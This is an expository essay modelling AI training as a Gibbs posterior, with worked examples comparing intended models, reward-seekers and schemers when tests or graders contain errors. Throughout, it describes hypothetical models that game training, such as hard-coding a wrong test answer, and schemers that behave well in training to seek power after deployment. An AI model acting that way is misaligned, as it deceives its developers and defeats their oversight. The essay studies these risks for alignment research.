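# Gibbs Posteriors in AI Training: When a Small Loss Advantage Outweighs the Prior

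## What training selects when the reward is imperfect

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over competing hypotheses. It weights each hypothesis by its prior plausibility and how well it fits the data, so a better fit can make up for lower prior plausibility, and vice versa. In AI safety, the idea bears on the disputed question of what kind of model training produces. Developers shape a modern model's motives indirectly, by scoring its behaviour and letting an automatic procedure adjust the model, and quite different motives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. The motive still matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out, models that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once in use. One much-debated worry is that a model might behave well in training only to gain influence afterwards.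 Estimates of how likely this is rest partly on an account of how training selects between candidate models, and one popular account fails when the scoring contains mistakes.

### Training as selection among hypotheses

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps, most of which make well-scored outputs slightly more likely. The score may be a loss, which training is meant to lower, or a reward, which it is meant to raise. Reward is usual in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and a program or a human rater scores the attempt. For now, the two are interchangeable, because the loss on an attempt is the maximum reward minus the reward it received. Mean loss is the average loss per training example, and total loss is the sum over all n examples.

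Treating training as selection means ignoring the individual steps and considering the possible end products. A hypothesis is one way the trained model might work, such as "follows the developer's intent" or "seeks reward". Each hypothesis has a prior weight, which is its probability before the training data or rewards are taken into account. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) make the prior concrete for small networks by setting the parameters at random many times and counting how often the network computes a given function. For a language model about to enter reinforcement learning, the prior also has to reflect the effects of earlier training on human text. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use "implicit priors" to cover nearly everything that affects a model's motives other than the way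 training scores its behaviour.

Real training does not draw a finished model from a list. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the strongest version of this idea, that training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior, as likely false for real networks but useful as a starting point. One reason for doubt is that the path training takes can affect which model it produces. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that tries a trick for inflating its reward early in training, incurs a few penalties, and never tries anything similar again, although a subtler version would have increased its reward. The priors and scores of the possible final models would not predict this outcome.

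### A coding task with a wrong test

Suppose a company trains a coding model on 1,000 tasks. Each task comes with a file of tests that the model can read. The model earns a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Its loss on the task is 1 minus the reward. One task asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. The test writer forgot this rule, so one test requires the answer "yes" for 1900. The other 999 tasks have correct tests, and the model can pass all of them. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

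Three hypotheses about the finished model are enough to begin with.

The intended model does what its developers wanted, even when that earns less reward. It writes a correct leap-year function, but the test for 1900 is wrong, so the function fails and the model earns nothing on that task. Its total loss over the 1,000 tasks is 1, and its mean loss is 0.001.

The reward-seeker is a model whose goal is high reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the classic version as wanting high reward on the current episode, which is one stretch of activity that training scores. The reward-seeker reads the test file, adds a special case for 1900 and passes, with a total loss of 0.

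The schemer wants something beyond training, such as influence after deployment. It seeks reward because a model that scores well is more likely to keep its present motives and be deployed with them. The schemer adds the same special case, and its total loss is also 0.

Both the reward-seeker and the schemer are training-gaming, which means working out what the training process scores highly and doing that, whatever the motive. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power in deployment, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. They think reward-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following local incentives that resemble those in training. They add that a schemer may sometimes give up reward for another advantage, for instance by doing poor work on safety research. The leap-year example ignores this complication and assumes that the two earn equal reward.

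A reward is imperfect, in the sense used here, if it sometimes scores unintended behaviour above intended behaviour. Wrong tests are a realistic example. Mallen and Shlegeris build their account around a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the output. They observe that a motive to pass the correct tests does not earn the highest reward, since the agent could earn more by passing the erroneous tests as well. Cotra (2022), in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers other flaws with the same effect. Human raters may have biases that a model could exploit, and security holes could let it edit the record of its actions before a rater sees them, or make a click on "thumbs down" register as "thumbs up". Cotra was unsure how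 often a model would exploit the security holes, and thought this more speculative than exploiting biases.

The example still needs priors. Suppose that before this training begins, the weights of the intended model, the reward-seeker and the schemer are in the ratio 2,048 : 2 : 1. The intended model then has about 99.85% of the weight, perhaps because earlier training on human text and instructions gave the model a strong tendency to do as people ask.

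Ratios like these are easier to handle as logarithms, because multiplying ratios becomes adding their logarithms. The log odds between two hypotheses are the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, measured in bits for base 2 and in nats for the natural logarithm. One bit is a factor of two and one nat is a factor of about 2.718, so one bit equals about 0.693 nats. The intended model outweighs the reward-seeker 1,024 to 1, which is 10 bits or 6.93 nats, and outweighs the schemer 2,048 to 1, which is 11 bits.

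### Hard conditioning

Now suppose a colleague corrects the mistake in the test before training starts. All three models now pass all 1,000 tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which one training produced.

On the simplest rule, nothing. That rule is hard conditioning: discard every hypothesis that does not fit the data perfectly, and keep the prior ratios among the rest. Mingard and colleagues write it out for functions f and training data S:

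P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(f) is the prior weight of f, and P(S) is the combined prior weight of all the functions that fit. P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so their posterior weights have the same ratio as their prior weights. In the corrected example, that ratio is 2,048 : 2 : 1, and it would be the same after a million such tasks.

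Hard conditioning has experimental support. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that people typically train large networks until they make no errors on the training set, because the networks have enough capacity to do so. Every network still under consideration then fits the training set perfectly. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment on tasks such as classifying images, stopped each run once it reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and discarded the runs that never did. The functions that ordinary training found most often were, to a good approximation, those to which hard conditioning gave the most weight.

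Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) bases an argument about scheming on the same foundation. Its "deceptively aligned" models correspond to the schemers in the leap-year example. Hubinger compares classes of model that all perform perfectly in training, even after developers have searched hard for examples that would tell them apart. Since training performance can't distinguish these models, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the learning procedure's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Hubinger illustrates this with a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When an experimenter swaps the colours, the network sorts by colour rather than form, although either rule fitted the training data.

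Hubinger gave one version of the argument about scheming for a world in which the path training takes matters a great deal and another for a world in which it hardly matters, and leaned slightly towards the second. In that second world, training can in effect reach every solution with minimal loss and settles on the one its biases favour. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues are part of the evidence for this view. This is why simplicity has mattered so much in arguments about scheming. If all the candidates reach minimal loss, only the ratio of their priors distinguishes them, and that ratio may favour a schemer because almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, would motivate it to perform well in training.

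### One wrong test

If we put the mistake back, the intended model fails one task in 1,000, and hard conditioning removes it altogether. The table compares this result with the opposite treatment, in which we treat the failure as negligible and proceed as if all three models still fit.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Total loss | Share under hard conditioning | Share if the failure does not count |
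|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | 2,048 | 1 | 0% | 99.85% |
| Reward-seeker | 2 | 0 | 66.7% | 0.10% |
| Schemer | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 0.05% |

Neither answer is credible. Under hard conditioning, a single typing error in a test file reduces the intended model's probability from nearly one to zero, even if the prior favors that model by a trillion to one. One wrong test among a billion correct ones has the same effect as one among ten. The rule can also fail to give any answer. If the model cannot see the test files and the leap-year task appears twice, once with the right answer for 1900 and once with the wrong one, no function passes both copies, so P(S) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Version space learning, an older method that eliminates logical rules when examples contradict them, has long had the same problem with noisy data, since two inconsistent examples can leave it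 with no rules.

None of this counts against the experiments on small networks, because Mingard and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data are exact, noise-free values of the function they want to infer. Hard conditioning is appropriate under that assumption, but an imperfect reward violates it. An imperfect reward also gives us less reason to hope that a more thorough search for revealing examples will eliminate the unwanted candidates. When a listener asked whether a model might come to care about the reward signal, Hubinger replied that training would eventually include cases where the signal conflicts with the developers' wishes, and that these would expose such a model. The leap-year task is one of these cases, but its score favours the reward-seeker.

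Ignoring the failure is the opposite mistake. If one failed task in 1,000 changes nothing, it is hard to say why ten or 500 would. Yet training puts heavy pressure on a model that fails half its tasks to change, and *Physics of RL* (2026) assumes that patterns of thought correlated with high reward grow throughout reinforcement learning. An argument that treats a nearly perfect model as perfect therefore ignores the only way the intended model and its rivals differ in training.

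Mallen and Shlegeris sensibly argue that a flawed reward makes the intended motives less than maximally fit, which doesn't rule them out but counts against them more as the shortfall grows. They compare training to Bayesian inference and advise against simply predicting the motive that the rewards boosted most, because the prior also affects the result. One reason they give is that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to where it started.

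Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) illustrates a rule of this kind with a forecaster who must answer a series of yes-or-no questions with the help of K experts. If one expert is infallible, the forecaster can ignore anyone who has ever been wrong and follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake by the forecaster then eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, so the forecaster makes at most log₂ K mistakes, or 10 with 1,024 experts. Without an infallible expert, this method fails once every expert has made a mistake, which typically happens quite soon, according to the book. The forecaster can instead multiply an expert's weight by a fixed factor, 1 − ε, after each of that expert's errors and take a weighted vote. With ε set to one half, the forecaster's mistakes stay below 4 times those of the best expert plus 4 ln K. If the best of the 1,024 experts errs five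 times, the forecaster makes fewer than 48 mistakes, however long the series runs.

Applying the same halving to the coding model reduces the intended model's 10-bit lead over the reward-seeker by one bit for each task with a wrong test. One such task leaves a lead of 9 bits, or 512 to 1. Ten would make the two equal, and twenty would put the reward-seeker ahead by 1,024 to 1. The outcome now depends on the size of both the prior advantage and the fit advantage.

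Slivkins's forecaster is free to choose the halving factor. Nobody chooses it for a neural network: how sharply a given training run discriminates between a slightly better score and a slightly worse one is a fact about that run, and someone has to estimate it. That makes three quantities to estimate for any pair of hypotheses:

- the prior gap, which is the difference in their log prior weights (10 bits between the intended model and the reward-seeker in the example);
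- the loss gap, which is the difference in their loss under the reward that the developers actually use (a total of 1, or a mean of 0.001 per task);
- the temperature, which sets how strongly total loss counts against the prior, a higher temperature leaving the prior more influence (a halving per unit of loss, or 0.693 nats, in the calculation just made).

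## Writing training as a Gibbs posterior

The halving rule took one bit off the intended model's lead for every wrong test. It belongs to a family of rules that differ only in how heavily they penalise loss. Write L(h) for the total loss of a hypothesis h over n training examples, which is n times its mean loss. The Gibbs posterior gives h a weight of

prior(h) × exp(−β × L(h)), which is the same as prior(h) × exp(−βn × mean loss of h).

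Dividing each weight by Z, the sum of all the weights, turns the weights into probabilities. Each extra unit of loss multiplies a hypothesis's weight by exp(−β), where β is the inverse temperature. Halving the weight for each unit of loss therefore corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.693. In the coding task with one wrong test, this value of β leaves the intended model with 99.7% of the probability, whereas hard conditioning left it with none.

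The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of finding a system in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−βE). A hot system, with low β, visits states of many different energies, and a cold one settles into the lowest-energy states. Statisticians have other names for β, including "learning rate" (Martin and Syring, 2022, *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*), which can be confusing here because machine-learning engineers use that term for the size of each training step.

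### A compromise between loss and prior

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the exact solution to a simple optimisation problem. Suppose we can pick any distribution q over the hypotheses. We want the average total loss under q to be low, and we also want q to stay close to the prior. A common measure of how far q has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ prior) = Σ q(h) × ln[q(h) / prior(h)], summing over all hypotheses.

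It is zero when q equals the prior, and it grows as q shifts weight onto hypotheses that the prior makes unlikely. Putting all the weight on one hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024, for instance, costs ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. If each nat of divergence has a price of 1/β, the quantity to minimise is

F(q) = Σ q(h) × L(h) + KL(q ‖ prior) / β.

Now multiply through by β and write βL(h) as −ln exp(−βL(h)). The two terms merge into one sum:

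βF(q) = Σ q(h) × ln[q(h) / (prior(h) × exp(−βL(h)))].

The denominator is the Gibbs weight of h, which equals Z times its Gibbs posterior probability g(h). Taking Z outside the sum leaves

βF(q) = KL(q ‖ g) − ln Z.

Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. So F is at its minimum only when q is the Gibbs posterior.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, give a reason to measure the distance from the prior by KL divergence. They consider a statistician who wants to learn about some quantity, such as a median, and links it to the data through a loss function instead of a complete probability model. Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that the statistician should end up with the same beliefs whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches. They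 prove that, when beliefs come from minimising expected loss plus a penalty for leaving the prior, only the KL penalty meets this requirement. A second proof derives the same exponential form from coherence and four further assumptions, including that a higher loss lowers a hypothesis's probability and that adding the same constant to every loss leaves the beliefs unchanged.

The halving rule is coherent because it gives the same result whether the tests are processed together or in batches. Ten wrong tests cut the intended model's relative weight by a factor of 1,024, and two batches with five wrong tests each cut it by a factor of 32 twice, which is also a factor of 1,024. A rule that penalised the mean loss of each batch would not be coherent. Ten failures in 1,000 tasks give a mean loss of 0.01. If the tasks are split into two equal batches with five failures each, each batch also has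 a mean loss of 0.01, so the total penalty doubles to 0.02 even though the data are the same.

This argument has a gap when applied to neural networks, though. Bissiri and colleagues show how a person ought to revise beliefs, but a training algorithm need not follow the same rule. In training, coherence is an empirical assumption that the order and grouping of the examples make no difference to which model comes out. That assumption fails for the AI that abandoned a reward trick after a few early penalties.

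PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") theory offers a different kind of support. It concerns guarantees about how well a predictor drawn at random from a posterior will do on new examples. Martin and Syring describe a result by Tong Zhang that, under suitable conditions, bounds the expected loss on new data by the mean training loss plus KL(q ‖ prior) / (βn). This bound is F(q) divided by n, so the Gibbs posterior minimises it too. A learning procedure that behaved roughly like a Gibbs posterior would therefore tend to generalise, as large networks do. But the guarantee only covers loss as the training process scores it, so if graders repeat their mistakes on new examples, a model that exploits those mistakes also generalises in this sense.

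Neither derivation is about gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains real networks. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as a central open question whether singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that covers models like neural networks, predicts the solutions gradient descent selects. So the Gibbs posterior is best treated as a model of training and judged by its predictions.

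### From the prior to the best fit

At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so the posterior equals the prior and training gives no information about which model to expect.

At β = 1 the formula becomes ordinary Bayesian inference, provided the loss is log loss. Log loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer training counts as correct. A model that gave that answer 20% has a loss of 1.61 nats. L(h) is the sum of these losses, and adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so exp(−L(h)) is the probability that h gave to the whole set of answers, called the likelihood. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the total over all models. *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism* (McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel, 2019) sets the two formulas side by side, with the exponentiated loss in place of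 the likelihood.

Log loss with β other than 1 gives a power likelihood, a term used in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025). With β = 0.5, the probability of each example is replaced by its square root, so a million examples count for as much as half a million would at β = 1. We can think of βn as an effective number of examples.

As β grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest loss. The ratio of the weights of two hypotheses A and B is their prior ratio times exp(−β × [L(A) − L(B)]). If A has even a slightly higher loss, this ratio shrinks to zero. If the losses are equal, the exponential is 1 for every β and the prior ratio is unchanged. When at least one hypothesis fits perfectly, the limit is therefore the same as hard conditioning. When none does, as with the two contradictory leap-year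 tests, the limit still keeps the hypotheses with the lowest loss, so there is no division by zero.

Hard conditioning can occur even when β is not extreme. A hypothesis that gives zero probability to an answer that training counts as correct has infinite log loss, so any β above zero eliminates it. Hypotheses that make all-or-nothing predictions can be eliminated this way, so the assumption of exact, noise-free data matters as much as the temperature.

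Some work on Bayesian neural networks uses "tempered posterior" for a different formula, which raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power β. In that version, β scales the prior gap and the loss gap together, so it can never change which hypothesis is more probable. In the formula used here, β can change this because it scales only the loss.

### Why the data do not fix β

Suppose the coding company starts marking each task out of 100 instead of out of 1, so that every loss becomes 100 times larger. The ranking of hypotheses stays the same, but the exponent in the Gibbs posterior grows a hundredfold unless β is divided by 100. Martin and Syring give this as the reason that β has to appear at all. A value of β is meaningless without the units of loss. β = 1 has a special meaning for log loss in nats, but no value of β has one for a pass-or-fail reward.

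β can't be estimated from the data as if it were one more unknown in an ordinary Bayesian model. Ordinary Bayesian inference compares models by how much probability they gave to the data, and the comparison is fair because each model has a total probability of 1 to spread over all the data sets that could have occurred. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, points out that exponentiated losses have no such fixed total. If losses are never negative, Z is largest at β = 0, so choosing β to maximize Z would always mean ignoring the data. Subtracting a large enough constant from every loss leaves the posterior at any given β unchanged but makes the preferred β infinite. Martin and Syring conclude that the data carry no direct information about β. They add that the derivations by Zhang and by Bissiri and colleagues don't determine β either, since both hold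 for every positive β.

β changes how concentrated the posterior is. Martin and Syring simulated data from a known distribution and computed Gibbs posteriors for its 70th percentile, with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The centre of the posterior hardly moved, but the posterior was much wider at the lower values of β.

Even with log loss, β = 1 is a risky default when some labels are wrong. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies a learning rule that balances a measure of training error against λ times the KL divergence from the prior, so λ corresponds roughly to 1/β. Setting λ = 1 gives a version of the Bayesian posterior, which can overfit the noise however much data it receives. By the paper's formula, if the best available predictor is wrong on 10% of new examples, the rule with λ = 1 can in the worst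 case stay at about 28% error. For the rule to reach the best predictor's error rate reliably, λ has to grow with the number of examples, ideally about as fast as the square root of that number.

A developer of a statistical method can take that advice, but it would be a coincidence if training a neural network produced the value of β that predicts best. If it did, βn would grow only as the square root of n, so a hundred times more data would give the loss gap ten times more influence. Bissiri and colleagues note that one known comparison is enough to determine β, which can be calculated from the loss gap between two hypotheses and the resulting shift in their odds. For neural networks, that comparison has to come from experiments on trained models.

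### The log-odds rule

Most questions about scheming compare two hypotheses, and for two hypotheses the formula simplifies. Divide the posterior probability of A by that of B. Both contain the same Z, which cancels. Taking natural logarithms of what remains gives

posterior log odds of A over B = prior log odds of A over B + βn × (mean loss of B − mean loss of A).

Because Z cancels, other hypotheses don't affect this comparison. A third candidate that fits better than both might take nearly all the probability, but the ratio between A and B would stay the same.

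If B has the higher prior weight and A the lower loss, the two terms pull in opposite directions. They cancel when

mean loss gap = prior gap in nats / (βn).

This is the break-even gap. A hypothesis with a lower prior than its rival has a higher posterior exactly when its mean loss advantage exceeds this gap.

### A million graded examples

Suppose the company now trains a larger coding model on 1,000,000 graded examples. Each example contains a problem and several candidate answers, and training lowers the log loss on the answer the grader marks as correct. In 1,000 examples, or 0.1%, the grader marks a wrong answer as correct. These numbers, like those in the leap-year task, are illustrative.

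The prior favors the intended model over training-gaming by 100 bits (69.3 nats), or about 10³⁰ to 1, compared with 10 bits in the earlier example. The reward-seeker and the schemer behave alike here, so a single training-gaming hypothesis can stand for both. The intended model and the training-gaming model have the same loss on the 999,000 correctly graded examples. On the other 1,000, the training-gaming model predicts the grader's mistake slightly better, so its loss is 0.1 nats lower on each. For example, it might give the wrongly marked answer a probability of 22.1% where the intended model gives it 20%.

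The total gain is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 nats, and the mean loss gap is 0.0001 nats per example. At β = 1, the log odds of training-gaming over the intended model are

−69.3 + 100 = 30.7 nats,

so training-gaming wins by about 21 trillion to 1. At β = 0.5 the loss gap counts for half as much:

−69.3 + 50 = −19.3 nats.

Now the intended model wins, by about 245 million to 1. The two draw level at β = 69.3 / 100 = 0.693. (This matches the halving rule's β only because the example sets 100 bits against 100 nats.)

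The derivation from F gives the same result by weighing loss against divergence from the prior. Moving all the weight onto the training-gaming model lowers the loss by 100 nats but requires 69.3 nats of divergence. At β = 1, each nat of divergence offsets one nat of loss reduction, so the move lowers F. At β = 0.5, each nat of divergence offsets two, for a total of 138.6, so the move raises F.

Nobody should take odds of 21 trillion to 1 at face value for a real training run. The posterior is extreme because the two large terms rarely come close to cancelling. In this example, raising β from about 0.65 to 0.74 changes the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the intended model to 99 to 1 against it. Because the inputs are uncertain, we should be much less confident than the calculated odds imply. Someone who thought β = 0.5 and β = 1 equally likely, and accepted the other numbers, should put the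 probability of training-gaming at about one half.

The example also assumes that gaming does not raise the loss on correctly graded examples, which may favor the training-gaming model too much. That model might work out what the grader will reward when it could just solve the problem. Suppose this raises its loss by 0.0001 nats on each of the 999,000 correctly graded examples, a thousandth of what it gains on each misgraded one. The total increase is 99.9 nats, which leaves a net gain of 0.1 nats. At β = 1 the intended model would then keep 69.2 nats of its 69.3-nat advantage. Even a tiny increase in loss per example can cancel the benefit of the grader's errors when correctly graded examples greatly outnumber misgraded ones.

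### Break-even gaps for other numbers

At β = 1, the break-even gap in the main example is 69.3 nats divided by a million examples, or 0.0000693 nats per example. The grader would have to get 693 examples wrong to produce this gap, at a gain of 0.1 nats per error. The table gives break-even gaps for other cases in millionths of a nat per example. In these units, the mean loss gap in the main example is 100.

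| Prior gap | Examples (n) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 6,931 | 13,863 | 69,315 |
| 10 bits | 1 million | 6.93 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| 100 bits | 1,000 | 69,315 | 138,629 | 693,147 |
| 100 bits | 1 million | 69.3 | 138.6 | 693 |
| 100 bits | 1 billion | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 bits | 1 million | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 |
| 1,000 bits | 1 billion | 0.693 | 1.39 | 6.93 |

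With 1,000 examples, a mean loss gap of 100 millionths is far too small to outweigh even a 10-bit prior lead. With a billion examples, the same gap outweighs a 1,000-bit lead at every temperature in the table. With a million examples, the result depends on the size of the prior lead and on β. In the 100-bit row, the loss gap outweighs the prior at some values of β but not at others.

Only the ratio of the prior gap to βn matters, so making the prior gap ten times larger in bits has the same effect as using a tenth of the data or a tenth of the β. The arguments that the prior strongly favours the intended model and that gaming gets slightly lower loss are therefore each incomplete. The rows for larger n assume that the extra examples are as badly graded as the original ones. If a company grew its data set a thousandfold by adding only perfectly graded examples, the total gain would stay at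 100 nats and the mean gap would fall by a factor of a thousand.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The parts of this calculation are known, but nobody appears to have published it in this form for scheming under an imperfect reward. The formula and its log-odds rule come from statistics. The idea that flawed scoring can favour a schemer is also familiar. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states in words that a deceptively aligned model can get lower loss than an aligned one by gaming an imperfect specification.

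The closest published calculation seems to be by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one, using singular learning theory. Leaving out smaller terms, and in the notation used here with β = 1 and log loss, their result is

log odds of misaligned over aligned = n × (mean loss of aligned − mean loss of misaligned) + (λ of aligned − λ of misaligned) × ln n.

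Here λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, and not the λ of Zhu and colleagues. It appears because a hypothesis about a neural network covers a region of parameter settings, and fewer of them fit well as the data grows. Levine explains that the prior weight of the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, ε is about 1/n, so their prior weight is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight, λ ln n, is the penalty for complexity.

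Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the training data specify the intended behaviour correctly, so the aligned solution has the lower loss and the misaligned one has only its simplicity. These advantages are the reverse of those in the example of a million graded answers. Suppose the aligned solution is better by 0.0001 nats per example and its learning coefficient is higher by 5. The posterior then favours the misaligned solution until n / ln n reaches 50,000, at about 670,000 examples, and favours the aligned one after that. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between computer programs, where a wrong program that fits well on average and has a low learning coefficient can dominate a correct one at small or moderate n. In both cases the correct solution wins with enough data, whereas under an imperfect reward, more data of the same quality favours the training-gaming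 model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that training does not always find the parameters the posterior favours. But they cite experiments in which small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, first approached a simpler solution and later a more complex one with lower loss. Their formula predicts this order as n grows.

Their complexity term also grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, so part of what looks like a fixed prior preference for one kind of model may grow with the amount of training, although far more slowly than the loss term does. At 1,000 examples, a difference of 5 in the learning coefficient adds 5 × ln 1,000, or 34.5 nats. At a million examples, the same difference adds 69.1 nats, almost exactly the intended model's lead in the example above.

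## Putting a number on the prior gap

We made up the intended model's 100-bit lead in the example of a million graded answers. Published arguments about the prior rarely give a figure. They claim that one kind of model is simpler than another, or that there are more ways to be one than the other, and we can't compare such a claim with a loss gap until we convert it to nats. We can convert it using description length, the number of possible goals or the volume of parameter space, and the choice can change the result by a factor of a million.

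### Bits of description

A simplicity prior gives the algorithm that a network implements a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that algorithm. An algorithm that needs k more bits than its rival therefore has a log prior about 0.693k nats lower.

Each extra bit of program length halves the prior because it halves the number of ways to fill the memory that contain the program. Suppose a 100-bit memory is filled by tossing coins. A program that fixes 30 of the bits leaves 70 free, so 2^70 of the possible fillings contain it, while only 2^60 contain a program that fixes 40 bits. The shorter program therefore turns up 1,024 times as often, a prior gap of 10 bits, or 6.93 nats.

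Hubinger's simplicity argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses this measure. Hubinger divides a model into world knowledge, a planning procedure, and a goal. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs the knowledge and the planning, so Hubinger assumes that these add the same complexity to every candidate and compares only the goals. A model that holds the developers' objective directly has to encode all of it. A model that holds a pointer to the objective, such as "whatever these instructions ask for", needs one precise enough to pick out the right thing in every case. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to work out what training rewards. As the developers' objective becomes more complex, the first two models also become more complex, while the schemer does not.

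Hubinger did see one bias against schemers. A training process that favoured fast algorithms would disfavour them, because they have to reason from their own goal to good behaviour each time and so compute more per answer. But Hubinger doubted that developers would want such a process. In an experiment on translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger did not know how big the schemer's advantage was, and contrasted being "10 bits underwater" with being 10,000 bits underwater, or 6.93 and 6,931 nats. The running example's loss gap of 100 nats is about fourteen times the first figure and one seventieth of the second.

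### How much could a simpler goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to set an upper limit on the saving. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters.

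Carlsmith considered even this far too generous. A schemer has to understand honesty anyway to pass as honest, so the only saving comes from which concept is connected to the model's motives. Suppose the network has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can identify any of them, so if the intended goal has a label of about average length, choosing the simplest goal instead saves at most 50 bits.

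Carlsmith considers this tiny because, at one parameter per bit, it is one twenty-billionth of the network. That comparison makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for work that earns more reward, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most compelling. But that benefit belongs in the loss gap, and including it in the prior as well would count it twice. The prior depends only on the number of bits, not the size of the network. Fifty bits is 34.7 nats, or odds of about 10^15 to 1. At one bit per parameter, the rejected figure of 999,999 would be about 693,000 nats, which would far outweigh every loss gap in the examples so far.

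The saving could also be negative. Carlsmith points out that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about reward and about when to defect. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, so even a little extra machinery would use up the saving. Hubinger answers that the general planning procedure does this reasoning when the model runs, which takes time but adds nothing to the description. The sign of the gap may depend on which of them is right.

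Carlsmith also notes that if training selects hard for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, we should expect a schemer with an extremely simple goal, even one unrelated to its training. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and anyone who shares that scepticism should also doubt that the prior depends only on description length.

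The gap also depends on the choice of programming language, because the same algorithm can be short in one language and long in another. Theorists often ignore this because translating between two languages adds at most a constant, but that constant is the length of a translator, which could easily exceed 100 bits. The choice of language could therefore reverse the sign of a gap of the size Carlsmith considers. For example, a model that has already learned from human text may have a very short internal expression for "do what the user means".

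### Counting goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of the second kind of argument. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger's version compares a schemer to Blaise Pascal, who would follow the Bible to stay out of hell whatever else he cared about. Many goals would lead a model to behave well in training to gain something later, while comparatively few goals match what the developers intended.

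If every goal is equally likely, the prior gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. A million scheming goals for each intended one gives 13.8 nats. To reach the 69.3 nats of the running example, the ratio would have to be about 10³⁰ to 1. Without the assumption of equal likelihood there is a second term:

prior gap = ln(ratio of the counts) + ln(ratio of the average weight per goal).

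Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that nobody has justified setting the second term to zero. Doing so relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason not to. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If they are "it schemes" and "it doesn't", indifference makes scheming 50% likely, and it does the same for any other event divided this way.

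They support the objection with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training problems, and almost all of them give wrong answers everywhere else. If the prior weights every function equally, the log prior probability of the function that adds correctly is about 990 million nats lower than that of the rest combined. Yet networks trained on such problems do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

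Hubinger and others replied in the comments that we should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. A simple function has many more implementations than a complicated one, because a short program leaves more bits free. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", as in the example of the 100-bit memory.

We can check this reply on the addition problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. The alternative is a table of arbitrary answers, and tables as a group may start with much more weight than addition. But a table matches a given training answer by luck only once in 19,999 times, so each of the 992 problems reduces the group's weight by 14.3 bits, for a total of 14,173. Addition ends up about 13,000 bits ahead. Counting programs therefore leads us to predict that the network will generalise, the opposite of what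 we predict by counting functions.

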